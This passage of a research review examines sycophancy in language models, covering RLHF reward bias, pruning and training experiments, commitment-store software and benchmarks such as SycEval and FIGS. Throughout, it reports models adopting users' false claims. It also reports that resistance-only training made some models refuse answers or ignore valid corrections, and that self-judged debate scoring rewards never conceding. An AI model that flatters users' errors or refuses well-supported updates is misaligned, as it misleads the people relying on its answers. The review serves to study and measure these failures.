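On new questions, the share of answers that Llama changed under the user's influence fell from 57% to 38%, and Qwen's fell from 51% to 29%. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect, and the pruned models did about as well as before on most other tasks.

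Both models also became less responsive to reliable outside sources, even when the source was correcting a mistake, although none of the examples used to choose the weights involved an outside source. The table shows how far a claim moved the model towards the suggested answer, in log-odds.

| Claim | Llama, before and after | Qwen, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer from the user | 5.6 → 3.6 | 16.4 → 9.4 |
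| A right answer from a reliable source | 6.1 → 2.9 | 24.9 → 18.7 |

Pruning cut Llama's response to good corrections by about half, but its response to the user's errors by only a third. It cut Qwen's response to good corrections by about a quarter and its response to errors by about two-fifths. Pruning therefore harmed useful learning in both models, but the amount of harm varied, which gives some hope that a better method could separate the response to corrections from the response to errors.

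When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, 30% to 39% of the weights were the same as in the original selection. The overlap was 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with fresh examples, and about 1% when they selected weights for factual recall. The two behaviours therefore depend on partly the same weights. Pruning had no consistent effect on excessive praise or on the validation of users' moral views, which may have other causes.

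If developers make a model less likely to accept claims in general, it also learns less from users and sources. An acceptance rule should instead increase the difference between how often the model accepts well-supported claims and how often it accepts poorly supported ones.

### Approval or too much weight?

The more common explanation of sycophancy is that training for human approval causes it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the language model to earn high rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this increases agreement with false beliefs. In their idealised version of training, the probability of each reply y to a prompt x changes like this:

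π<sub>new</sub>(y | x) ∝ π<sub>old</sub>(y | x) × e<sup>βr(x, y)</sup>

Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in 30% of its replies and corrects it in the rest. If agreeing replies all get 1 point more than correcting ones and β is 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e, and the rate of agreement goes from 30% to 54%. If correcting replies get 1 point more, the rate falls to 14%. A model that starts at 1% rises only to about 3%, so a mildly biased reward has little effect on a model that is confident of the facts.

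Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. For each of many prompts containing a mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with the reward models. Agreeing replies earned the higher average reward on about 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

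The bias could come from raters who prefer supportive replies, or from raters who share the user's misconception. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suspect that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. For example, a chat user who believes that antibiotics shorten the flu is likely to click the thumbs-up button when the assistant says so.

Shapira and colleagues' later paper offers the other explanation, that models give too much weight to claims in their context. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

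| Test | If models seek approval | If models over-weight claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert makes the false claim instead of the user | Weaker effect | Stronger effect | Stronger effect |
| Someone without credentials makes it instead of the user | Weaker effect | Similar effect | Weaker effect |
| The user and a credible source disagree | The model follows the user | The model follows the source | It follows the source more often |
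| The user will not see the answer | Weaker effect | No change | Little change |
| Stronger selection for reward | More agreement where the reward favours it | No clear prediction | More agreement where the reward favours it |

Most of the behavioural results favour over-weighting as the explanation, at least for factual questions. But the audience experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Both versions told the model that only factual correctness would affect its score, which gave it little reason to seek approval. A model that had learned during training to agree with users might also keep agreeing regardless of the audience.

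The explanations are also compatible, because one is about how training changes a model and the other is about what the model does afterwards. Rewarding agreement with users could teach a model to trust claims in general. Researchers could test this by attributing the same false claims to the user, a friend or a textbook, and comparing the model's responses before and after RLHF. If training increased only the user's influence, that would support the approval account. If it increased the influence of friends and textbooks by as much, approval training would be a cause of the over-weighting.

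The explanation affects the choice of remedy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false claim. They prove that a penalty of the right size prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so it wouldn't directly penalize a model for accepting a correct report. But they did not test it, and it requires knowing which claims are false. If sycophancy and useful learning depend on the same parts of the model, as the pruning suggests, the penalty might also make the model less responsive to good sources. Training would then need examples in which the model should change its answer.

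### Training in both directions

Some training teaches models only to resist persuasion. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) uses training examples in which someone argues for a wrong answer. The model's reply names the persuasive tactic, says that it is not factual evidence, and ends with "I maintain my answer". A model could learn from these examples to recognise bad arguments, but it could also learn to treat every argument as a tactic and never change its answer.

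In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) compared this kind of training with a balanced version. They had two models debate trivia questions and recorded different ways each conversation could go. A reply scored well if it was correct or led to correct answers later. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using examples of resisting persuasion, accepting it, or an equal mixture of both. The table shows accuracy when the other speaker is wrong and the model should keep its answer, and when the other speaker is right and the model should change its answer.

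| Model and training | Should keep its answer | Should change its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| Accepting only | 27.6% | 57.4% |
| Resisting only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no extra training | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training only to resist made both models very bad at accepting corrections. It did not even help the larger model keep its correct answers. In a related test, some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. The balanced models were the best at resisting and did not become worse at accepting corrections.

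Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the balanced 8B model decided. It changed its answer when it assigned a high probability to the new answer and a low one to its old answer, and these two probabilities alone predicted its decision in 96% of cases. The rule resembles the cautious attitude, but relies on the model's own sense of plausibility instead of arguments. It works for trivia, where a model can often recognise the right answer. It would be less useful for a user's test result, because the model can't work out the result from what it learned in training.

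Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, extended the approach to longer exchanges and to questions about safety. They first ask a model a question, then spend three turns trying to mislead it if its answer was right, or correct it if its answer was wrong. On the knowledge questions, GPT-4o gave up 51% of its right answers and corrected 85% of its wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B was close to being a credulous agent, giving up 97% of its right answers and correcting 99% of its wrong ones.

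Tan and colleagues then trained Llama on examples of both refuting misleading messages and accepting correct ones. Its accuracy on safety questions after misleading persuasion rose from 4% to 77%. They report that this training also made the model more receptive to corrections, while neither prompting nor training only to resist improved both skills.

These results show that a model can improve in both directions at once, so the trade-off is not inevitable. But both projects reward the model for ending up with the true answer, whereas an assistant has to judge how well a claim is supported at the time. In Tan and colleagues' data, misleading and corrective messages use the same techniques, such as citing experts or appealing to emotion. The model can tell them apart only by their content, so it again does better on questions it can already partly answer.

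Training a model to follow an acceptance rule would require questions it cannot answer alone and sources whose reliability it can learn or infer. If one source were right 90% of the time and another 50%, the model would do best by following the first and giving little weight to the second. Medical examples could come in pairs, with the same user speaking in the same confident tone. In one, the user says that antibiotics shorten the flu, and in the other, the user reports a test for bacterial pneumonia. A model that accepted both statements or rejected both would lose marks on one of them.

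## Keeping the record outside the model

Shapira and colleagues found that making a model less willing to accept claims can also make it worse at learning from good ones. A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and have separate software keep the user's and the model's commitment stores. The software could apply one rule to claims about medicine and another to a user's report of a fever, and check each of the model's replies before the user sees it.

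### Six steps for every turn

Suppose the user with the flu writes on a Thursday, "Since antibiotics shorten the flu, which one should I ask for? I've had a fever for three days." The software would work as follows:

1. It splits the message into moves. This message contains a question, a report about the fever, and two claims that the question takes for granted, namely that the user has flu and that antibiotics shorten it.
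2. It writes out each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "Three days" becomes "since Monday", because otherwise the entry would be out of date by Friday.
3. It compares each claim with the existing entries, so that a paraphrase doesn't create a duplicate. "Antibiotics get rid of flu faster" is the old claim in new words, but "antibiotics get rid of pneumonia faster" is a new claim.
4. It updates the speaker's store.
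5. It applies an acceptance rule to decide which of the user's claims also enter the assistant's store.
6. It checks the assistant's draft reply. It lists the claims that the draft makes or relies on, and sends the draft back if any of them is a user's claim that the assistant hasn't accepted.

Once the reply goes out, the software runs the first four steps on it and adds its claims to the assistant's store.

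A language model would have to do most of this work, since ordinary code can't recognise a paraphrase. The acceptance rule also needs a source of information about influenza, either a model or a medical reference.

The table follows the conversation through to the pneumonia. It leaves out the assistant's advice about antivirals.

| Turn | User's store | Assistant's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User: "Since antibiotics shorten the flu, which one should I ask for? I've had a fever for three days." | Antibiotics shorten flu; the user has flu; fever since Monday | The user has flu; fever since Monday |
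| 2. Assistant: "Antibiotics won't help you, because they don't work on the flu virus." | No change | The user has flu; fever since Monday; antibiotics don't work on the flu virus; the user has no bacterial infection; antibiotics won't help this user |
| 3. User: "My doctor said the same." | Antibiotics shorten flu; the user has flu; fever since Monday; the doctor said that antibiotics shorten flu | As after turn 2, plus: the user reports that the doctor said so |
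| 4. Assistant: "They don't work on flu, so your doctor may have had something else in mind. What did they prescribe?" | No change | No change |
| 5. User, days later: "A test shows I have bacterial pneumonia." | As after turn 3, plus: a test shows bacterial pneumonia | The user has flu; fever since Monday; antibiotics don't work on the flu virus; the user reports that the doctor said otherwise; a test shows bacterial pneumonia; antibiotics won't help this user (flagged) |
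| 6. Assistant: "Antibiotics can treat that, so my earlier advice no longer applies. Has your doctor started you on one?" | No change | As after turn 5, without the flagged advice, plus: antibiotics can treat the pneumonia |

The assistant's first draft fails the check if it names amoxicillin, because it then relies on a claim that only the user holds. A draft can rely on the flu and the fever, which the assistant has accepted as presumptions.

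The advice in turn 2 depends on the unstated premise that the user doesn't also have a bacterial infection. The software has to add this premise itself. A person can have flu and bacterial pneumonia at the same time, so if the software recorded only that the user has flu, the test result would contradict nothing in the store and the old advice would remain.

When the result arrives, the software removes that premise and flags the advice that depended on it. The assistant then retracts the advice openly. It keeps its statement about the flu virus, which a strict stability adjustment would have deleted. The user has not withdrawn the original claim, so it stays in the user's store.

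### A record of what still stands

He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, built a system with several of these parts. A language model, which they call the Interpreter, labels each utterance with one or more of eight operations. Ordinary code then updates a "dependency map", which records every claim, who made it, what it depends on and whether it still stands.

| Operation | What the speaker does | Effect on the map |
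|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reports something as a fact | Adds an active claim that rests on nothing else |
| Hypothesize | Proposes an explanation or a plan | Adds an active claim, linked to its reasons |
| Support | Gives evidence for a claim | Links the evidence to the claim |
| Undermine | Gives evidence against a claim | Marks an active claim as weakened |
| Revise | Retracts or contradicts a claim | Marks the claim as abandoned |
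| Expand awareness | Brings up something nobody had considered | Makes it available for later claims |
| Resolve | Settles on a claim | Marks the claim as resolved |
| Question | Asks something | Adds an open question |

Active and resolved claims are in good standing. To check a draft reply, the software finds the record of the reply's claim and follows the links to every claim it rests on, directly or indirectly. The reply is "grounded" if all of these claims are in good standing.

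The software can also follow the links in the other direction to find what a retraction affects. In one test dialogue, a team chooses a design for a shared document editor, partly because nobody has confirmed a plan for long-running documents. When the company later confirms the plan, the map flags the design choice for review but not a separate decision about access control.

He and colleagues tested the map mainly on question answering. A "native" version received each update from the benchmark in structured form. In an "end-to-end" version, GPT-4o worked out the updates from the raw text. In one benchmark, ReviseQA, a model must re-evaluate a conclusion after each of seven changes to the facts. GPT-4o got all seven right in 16% of scenarios on its own, 24% with retrieval (a search that selects relevant passages for the model to read), and 35% with the native version.

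Another benchmark gives the model a long list of facts in which later entries replace many earlier ones. On questions that combine several facts, GPT-4o mini answered 6.5% correctly with retrieval and 71.5% with the native version. Much of this gain came from a better search method, since accuracy was 23% when the map used the retrieval system's search method and only left out the replaced facts.

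The end-to-end version stayed within about two percentage points of the native one on the main measures, so extraction was not much of an obstacle here. But the changes in these benchmarks are clearly stated. On 20 long open-domain conversations, the end-to-end version had a smaller advantage. It scored 0.249 out of 1, against 0.202 for retrieval, when someone had revised a relevant premise. When every premise still held, it scored 0.347, against 0.353 for retrieval.

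### Whose claim is it?

The map stores each speaker's commitments, but the check uses only the links and whether each claim stands. The check was designed to keep replies consistent with the conversation. That may not require information about who holds each claim, but catching unsupported adoption does.

Suppose the Interpreter labels "antibiotics shorten the flu" as an observation. The claim is active at once and needs no support. A reply that recommends amoxicillin on the strength of it therefore passes the check. The correct reply, that antibiotics don't work on the flu virus, fails, because nobody has said so yet and a claim with no record counts as ungrounded. (The software could avoid this by adding the correction to the map first.)

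An objection from the assistant helps because it marks the user's claim as abandoned, so advice that depends on that claim no longer passes. But these rules give the advantage to whoever spoke last. The user can contradict the assistant, which marks the correction as abandoned, or repeat the original claim, which enters the map as a new, active record.

For the long conversations, He and colleagues added an "ownership rule" that prevents the assistant's statements from replacing the user's commitments. This is sensible for a user's plans or preferences, but it would also keep the claim about antibiotics active however often the assistant denied it.

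The check itself would need only a small change. Let Dep\*(c) be a draft's claim c together with everything it rests on, S the set of claims in good standing, and A the assistant's commitment store. The present test is

Dep\*(c) ⊆ S

and a test for unsupported adoption would be

Dep\*(c) ⊆ S ∩ A

with provisional entries in A for anything new that the assistant is asserting on its own account. The recommendation of amoxicillin would then fail, because the user's premise is not in A. Advice based on the fever would pass once the assistant had accepted the fever. The harder part is the acceptance rule, which a developer would have to add, because none of the published update rules copies a claim from one speaker's commitments to another's.

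The check also treats every reason as essential, the fault Reed found in Krabbe's rule. If advice rests on two independent reasons and the user withdraws one, the check counts the advice as ungrounded even though the other reason still supports it.

### Debates with separate stores

PERSUASIO, the debating platform in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, keeps each party's claims in a separate store and doesn't count silence as agreement. It implements Prakken's persuasion rules largely through calls to a language model. One call labels each sentence as one of six moves. Others check whether a new claim is already in the speaker's store, whether a sentence concedes a claim in the opponent's store, and whether it retracts one in the speaker's own.

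The researchers ran 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. A debater won if the opponent retracted their own opening claim or conceded the debater's. Separately, 3,234 people read pairs of short excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker.

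The readers ranked all nine AI systems above all 13 students, but in the formal ranking a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. The readers' favourite, a version of GPT-4o that combined several agents with retrieval, came 13th in the formal ranking, and the student they ranked last came tenth.

The researchers take this as a sign that the models' arguments are more polished than logical. But they acknowledge a serious weakness in the formal ranking, which is that each model judges for itself whether it has conceded or retracted its main claim. The ranking therefore partly measures how rarely a model concedes, since one that never does cannot lose, however bad its arguments are, and one that concedes readily will lose even when it is right. The researchers suggest comparing these results with a neutral judge's. They also did no significance tests, so some of the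 differences in rank may be due to chance.

Self-judging would be a bigger problem in an assistant. A model that has started to rely on a user's false claim may also fail to detect this, and its record would then show no error. Using a different model to keep the record is safer, although both models may tend to agree with the user.

PERSUASIO would also miss the premise of the user's opening question. It gives every sentence exactly one label, so "Since antibiotics shorten the flu, which one should I ask for?" counts as a question, and questions add nothing to either store.

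A model that debates well may still keep poor records. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) had people debate with language models, and tested the models' persuasiveness separately from their grasp of the debates' structure and context. They found that the models could keep up a coherent debate and change the beliefs of both participants and audiences. A model can do this without noticing that its opponent has just conceded a point, so developers should test a model on transcripts in which people have already marked the moves before relying on it to keep the commitment stores.

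### Letting the rules choose the move

Wells and Snaith (2023), in *On the Role of Dialogue Models*, propose using dialogue rules as a standard against which a language model can test its own replies. They argue that such rules remain useful however fluent models become, because they describe how a dialogue ought to go. For example, suppose a user claims that "antibiotics shorten the flu" and the assistant replies, "Rest, and drink plenty of water." The persuasion rules don't list that reply as a response to such a claim, so the comparison would show that the assistant had not addressed the claim.

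A later system gives the rules more control. *Formal Dialogue and Large Language Models* (Snaith and Wells, 2024) describes PrEFACE, a software library that sits between a dialogue program and a language model. The program works out which moves are legal, and the model only supplies the missing words. In the paper's example, the move is to argue for a claim, so the model completes the sentence "We should take climate change seriously because...".

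An assistant that had to complete "Antibiotics won't shorten your flu because..." could hardly agree with the user. But it might still write "because you've left it too late", which implies that antibiotics would have worked earlier. Snaith and Wells intend to verify what the model supplies, but say it is not yet clear what this would involve. The program also still needs an acceptance rule to decide whether to deny the claim in the first place.

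### Rewriting the user's message

It may be possible to get much of the benefit without keeping any record. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics and turned each one into statements with the same content, such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" and the plain claim that it is. Two models graded replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy. Replies to the questions scored close to zero, while replies to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher on average. Scores were higher still when the user wrote "I believe" or "I am convinced".

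Dubois and colleagues then tried turning statements back into questions. The table gives their estimates of sycophancy, on a scale where lower is better and only the differences between estimates matter.

| Treatment of the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model rewrites the statement as a question, then answers | 0.16 |
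| Another model rewrites it, and the answering model receives the question | −0.55 |

Rewriting a statement as a question removes the user's commitment and leaves the claim open. "Do antibiotics shorten the flu?" is a much better prompt than "Antibiotics shorten the flu." But rewriting a user's report of a fever the same way would produce "Have I had a fever for three days?", which the assistant can't answer. The 40 topics had no clear right answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewriting makes replies more accurate or how much useful information it loses.

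Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped much less. In a separate comparison, this change lowered the estimate from 1.42 to 1.19, while telling the model not to be sycophantic lowered it to 0.73. This is discouraging for commitment stores, because an entry such as "the user believes that antibiotics shorten the flu" gives the model almost the same sentence. Attributing the claim to the user may achieve little unless the software also acts on the claim, for example by turning it into a question or blocking a draft that relies on it.

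Rewording may also work better for some models than for others. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions and found that a model's tendency to follow an opinion is distinct from its sensitivity to how the user frames the opinion. Rewording would make little difference to a model that follows opinions however they are phrased.

Simple instructions take even less work, but their effects are hard to predict. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) used cases with two parties, one of them the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it significantly biased against the user, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B remained overwhelmingly sycophantic when given the same instruction. An assistant biased against its user might start to treat the reported fever as doubtful.

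A developer can also insert reminders during a conversation. In *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran 12-turn conversations with nine simulated users. Periodic "grounding" prompts reduced the models' endorsement of unsupported beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4. A single instruction giving the model a safety-minded persona did about as well, so repeating the prompt may be unnecessary. But with only nine simulated users, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

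### Has a store done better?

None of these studies compares a commitment store with rewriting or reminders. He and colleagues compared their map with retrieval and with models that read the raw text. They measured whether answers kept up with changing facts, but not whether a model adopted a user's false claims. The PERSUASIO debates had no comparison group without stores.

The closest evidence is from Wei and colleagues' experiment on promises, in which keeping a ledger stopped four of five models from carrying out lapsed promises. But those models kept their own ledgers, and the question was who could cancel a promise. A written policy can settle that question, but no policy can list every medical claim that an assistant should accept.

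Good models may also need little help tracking which steps depend on which. He et al. used 64 scenarios in which someone withdraws one step of an investigation, and the task is to find every later step that depended on it. The map got all 64 right, but the researchers had given it the correct links. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 61 right when it read an outline of the whole case and all 64 when it read only the relevant chain of steps.

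A store should still have an advantage in long conversations. Rewriting deals with one message at a time, so it can't connect a pneumonia test with advice the assistant gave days earlier. A fair comparison would give each method the same model and budget, and test them on both false claims and reports the assistant should accept. On current evidence, rewriting disputed claims as questions is the better choice for a short exchange. A store is worth trying when later advice depends on facts that may change, as they do during an illness.

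### Errors, cost and delay

A store's accuracy depends on how well the model filling it labels each move. PERSUASIO tested three models on labelling 60 sentences with the six moves, and their average F1 scores were 0.60 to 0.62 out of 1. The models often confused "why" with "question", but even with both moves left out, GPT-4o scored only about 0.75 on claims, reasons, concessions and retractions, the moves that change the stores.

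He and colleagues found a similar problem in a 13-turn conversation between engineers. The best Interpreter, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled 63% of the turns exactly right, and GPT-4o labelled 52%. On ReviseQA, by contrast, GPT-4o caught 4,355 of the 4,361 changes that removed a relevant premise. Patients talk more like the engineers. A patient who writes "turns out it's pneumonia" doesn't say which earlier claims are now wrong.

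"My doctor said the same" is also hard to interpret because the last claim before it in the transcript is the assistant's, so an extractor could wrongly record that the doctor agrees with the assistant. Matching claims can fail too. PERSUASIO asks a model whether a new claim is "semantically similar" to an existing one, and "antibiotics help with flu" is quite similar to "antibiotics help with pneumonia". If the software merged the two, the test result would seem to confirm the user's original claim.

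If the software gets each of four steps right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right only 66% of the time. A mistake in the store can also affect every later reply, whereas a model that rereads the transcript may recover. Each entry should therefore keep the speaker's original words, so that the software can go back to them when a draft depends on the entry.

The extra model calls cost money. In He and colleagues' end-to-end test, the Interpreter used about 97,000 tokens to process a 6,000-token list. Each question then needed a much shorter prompt using the map, so the token savings offset the initial processing after about 16 questions, but many chats contain only one or two. The Interpreter extracted an average of about 2,700 statements from each long conversation and had to compare each one with earlier statements.

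The calls to the language models also cause nearly all of the delay, since finding everything that a retraction affects takes less than a microsecond. Assistants usually display a reply as they write it, but one that checks its drafts has to finish and check the draft before displaying it, and start again if the draft fails. The software can save some calls by recording only the claims that someone disputes or that a draft relies on. The antibiotics and the fever would get entries. If the user mentions having caught the flu on a train, that can stay in the transcript, where the software can find it if it matters later.

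## Scoring conversations by who is committed to what

Commitment stores can also help test an assistant that doesn't keep one. An evaluator can go through a finished conversation, note which claims each party is committed to after every turn, and count the assistant's errors. The same count works for assistants that keep a store, rewrite their users' messages, or only have a good prompt, so evaluators can compare them fairly.

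### Four error rates

| Rate | Out of | The assistant errs when it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported adoption | User claims that it lacks adequate reason to accept | Asserts or relies on the claim | It names an antibiotic for the flu |
| Refused acceptance | User claims that it has adequate reason to accept | Disputes or ignores the claim | It still advises against antibiotics after the pneumonia test |
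| Misattribution | Claims that it attributes to the user | Attributes a claim that the user never made | It writes "you said you have asthma" when the user's brother has it |
| Unacknowledged retraction | Its own commitments that it later drops | Drops one without saying so | It recommends an antibiotic for the pneumonia and doesn't mention its earlier advice |

Scoring should count only claims that matter to the answer. An assistant that ignores a user's remark about catching the flu on a train has not refused to accept it. An assistant also has not adopted a claim if it reasons from the claim only conditionally, as in "if your doctor suspects a bacterial infection".

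The misattribution rate does not measure omissions, so the evaluator should also count any beliefs the assistant leaves out when a user asks for a list of them.

Each rate is easy to improve on its own. For example, an assistant that never changes its position has no retractions to acknowledge. Evaluators should therefore report the rates together, along with the number of cases used to calculate each one.

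### Why fewer adoptions can mean a worse assistant

The numbers in this table are invented. Two models each face 100 unsupported and 100 supported claims from users.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims adopted | 10 | 20 |
| Supported claims accepted | 30 | 90 |
| All user claims adopted | 40 | 110 |
| Unsupported adoption rate | 10% | 20% |
| Refused acceptance rate | 70% | 10% |

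Model A is much worse than Model B at distinguishing supported claims from unsupported ones. It accepts supported claims only 20 percentage points more often than unsupported ones, while for Model B the gap is 70 points. A test that counted only how often each model adopts unsupported claims would still rank Model A higher.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates this ability from a general willingness to say yes. Its measure of discrimination is

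d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of supported claims that the model accepts, F is the share of unsupported claims that it adopts, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Model A has a d′ of 0.76 and Model B has 2.12. If Model A became as willing as Model B to accept supported claims, but discriminated no better than before, it would adopt 70% of the unsupported ones. Instructions like those that Shapira and colleagues tested, which made models less receptive to users and to reliable sources alike, may change a model's willingness without improving its discrimination.

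Model A could still be the better choice if adopting an unsupported claim were more than six times as harmful as refusing a good one, because it adopts 10 fewer unsupported claims but refuses 60 more good ones. This threshold also depends on how common unsupported claims are. Wang and colleagues found a false presupposition in 13% of real chat questions. If the same share of claims were unsupported, adopting one would have to be about 40 times as harmful as refusing a good one.

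### What existing measures count

Most multi-turn sycophancy tests record whether the model changes its position. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, which does this in three settings. In the debate setting, the model has to defend an assigned position, such as that hydroelectricity is a sustainable source of energy. The user replies four times with the same sentence of disagreement, without giving an argument.

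SYCON Bench's main measure, the turn of flip, is the number of turns a model holds the expected position before first departing from it. The number of flips is how many times the model's position changes from one turn to the next, so a model that holds, gives in, recovers and gives in again has flipped three times. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.83 turns out of five and 2.63 flips, while the 72B version averaged 4.90 turns and hardly ever flipped.

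In these debates, a flip is a fair sign of unsupported adoption because the user offers no reason to change, but the measure doesn't work when the user does offer one. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, applied SYCON Bench's scoring to 55 conversations in which the user brings valid new evidence partway through. GPT-5.6 Luna flipped in 25 of them, and in 14 of those it had correctly updated its view and made no mistakes. In nine others, it never flipped because it accommodated the user throughout. Hong and colleagues did not design the measure for conversations with new evidence, but real users do bring it.

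SycEval, another benchmark, uses questions with known answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes its protocol. After the model answers, a second model writes a rebuttal with invented evidence. The rebuttal supports a plausible wrong answer if the first model was right, and the right answer if it was wrong. SycEval calls a change from right to wrong "regressive" and a change from wrong to right "progressive".

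Its overall sycophancy rate adds the two kinds of change together. According to *PARROT* (2025), this rate was about 58%, and most of the changes were progressive, meaning they corrected a mistake.

An evaluator could approximate the first two error rates from SycEval's data by separating the questions the model first answered correctly from the rest. The match would not be exact because SycEval scores whether answers are correct, while unsupported adoption depends on the model's reasons for changing its answer. For example, a model that switches to the right answer because of an invented citation is right by luck, unless the rebuttal made it recheck its work.

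Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, propose a measure called Resistance, which is the share of cases in which the model has not yet flipped after pushback t:

Resistance(t) = (cases that flip after t, or never) / (all cases)

Resistance(k) gives more detail than the average turn at which answers flip. Suppose one model keeps every answer until the third pushback and then abandons them all. Another abandons a fifth of its original answers at each of the first four pushbacks and keeps the last fifth. If an answer that never flips counts as lasting until turn 5, both models average 3, but Resistance(2) is 100% for the first and 60% for the second.

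Kim and colleagues pushed back on the models' answers four times, moving from mild confusion to open scepticism about the AI. On open-ended diagnoses, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 94% of its answers to the end, GPT-5 kept 83% and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 5%. All three companies have since released newer models. The scoring counts any change of answer as sycophancy, whether or not the first answer was right, so a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score.

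Kim and colleagues separated right answers from wrong ones on a set of research questions with the answers yes, no and maybe. GPT-5 gave up 88% of its right answers and only 68% of its wrong ones. The researchers conclude that models defend wrong answers more confidently. Hedging could explain part of the gap, since the models tended to choose "maybe" and stay with it. When the right answer is yes or no, "maybe" is wrong but hard to argue against.

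Pulipaka and colleagues' benchmark, FIGS, comes closest to counting both kinds of error. A simulated user adapts to the assistant's replies over ten turns, and a judge model applies separate rules for resisting pressure and for updating on evidence. The eight models they tested broke the rule about pressure in 33% of the sycophancy scenarios on average, and never broke the rule about evidence. The second result is less reassuring than it seems, because GPT-5.6 Luna's first answer was often already right in the 55 scenarios with new evidence, so it had nothing to change. A good test of refused acceptance needs an assistant that starts out wrong, or facts that change during the conversation, such as when a patient with the flu develops pneumonia.

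| Measure | Unsupported adoption | Refused acceptance | Misattribution | Unacknowledged retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn of flip | Yes | Counts as success | No | No |
| SycEval | Yes | Only after separating right first answers from wrong ones | No | No |
| Resistance | Mixed with justified changes | Counts as success | No | No |
| FIGS | Yes | Yes, but with few real opportunities | Partly, in how the assistant describes the user's experience | No |

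None of the four assesses whether an assistant admits that it has changed its mind. A reader can't check this from the latest reply alone, because the earlier commitment is elsewhere in the transcript.

Longer conversations also matter for the errors that these measures do count. Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94% of the failures their judge cited came after the assistant's first reply. *SPINE* (2026) challenges a model for up to 25 turns and bases each challenge on the model's last reply.

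### Following the user and abandoning one's own answer

A model might adopt a user's view because it follows whatever the user says, or because its own earlier answer has little influence on its later one. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, separate these explanations by writing the model's first answer themselves. In one of their items, a narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. The transcript shows the assistant judging this "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another. The user then says it was wrong, says it was acceptable, or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

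Let P(r, u) be the probability that the second verdict is "wrong", where r is the planted verdict and u is what the user says. W stands for "wrong", A for "acceptable" and n for the neutral remark. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Planted verdict | User says "wrong" | User says "acceptable" | Neutral remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Acceptable | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

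Deference, δ, compares the columns. It measures how far the verdict moves when the user changes sides and the planted verdict stays the same:

δ = ¼[P(W, W) + P(A, W) − P(W, A) − P(A, A)] = 0.25

Attachment, κ, compares the rows. It measures how far the verdict moves when the planted verdict changes and the user's opinion stays the same:

κ = ¼[P(W, W) + P(W, A) − P(A, W) − P(A, A)] = 0.15

After a neutral remark, attachment is

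κ<sub>n</sub> = ½[P(W, n) − P(A, n)] = 0.25

Huang and Cai call κ "commitment", but it measures the pull of earlier text on the model, not an obligation to defend a claim.

Capitulation, S, is how much more often the model abandons the planted verdict when the user opposes it than after a neutral remark. It follows exactly from the other three:

S = δ + (κ<sub>n</sub> − κ) = 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35

So 0.25 of this model's capitulation comes from following the user, and 0.10 comes from holding its own answer less firmly once the user states any opinion. Another model could have the same capitulation with a δ of 0.35 and no loss of attachment. In the base version of the open model OLMo-3 7B, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, capitulation was 0.54, of which deference accounted for 0.42.

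The neutral remark is an important control. At the end of the first stage of its training, OLMo-3 7B abandoned 46% of planted verdicts without any pressure. A test without this control would have counted all of these reversals as sycophancy.

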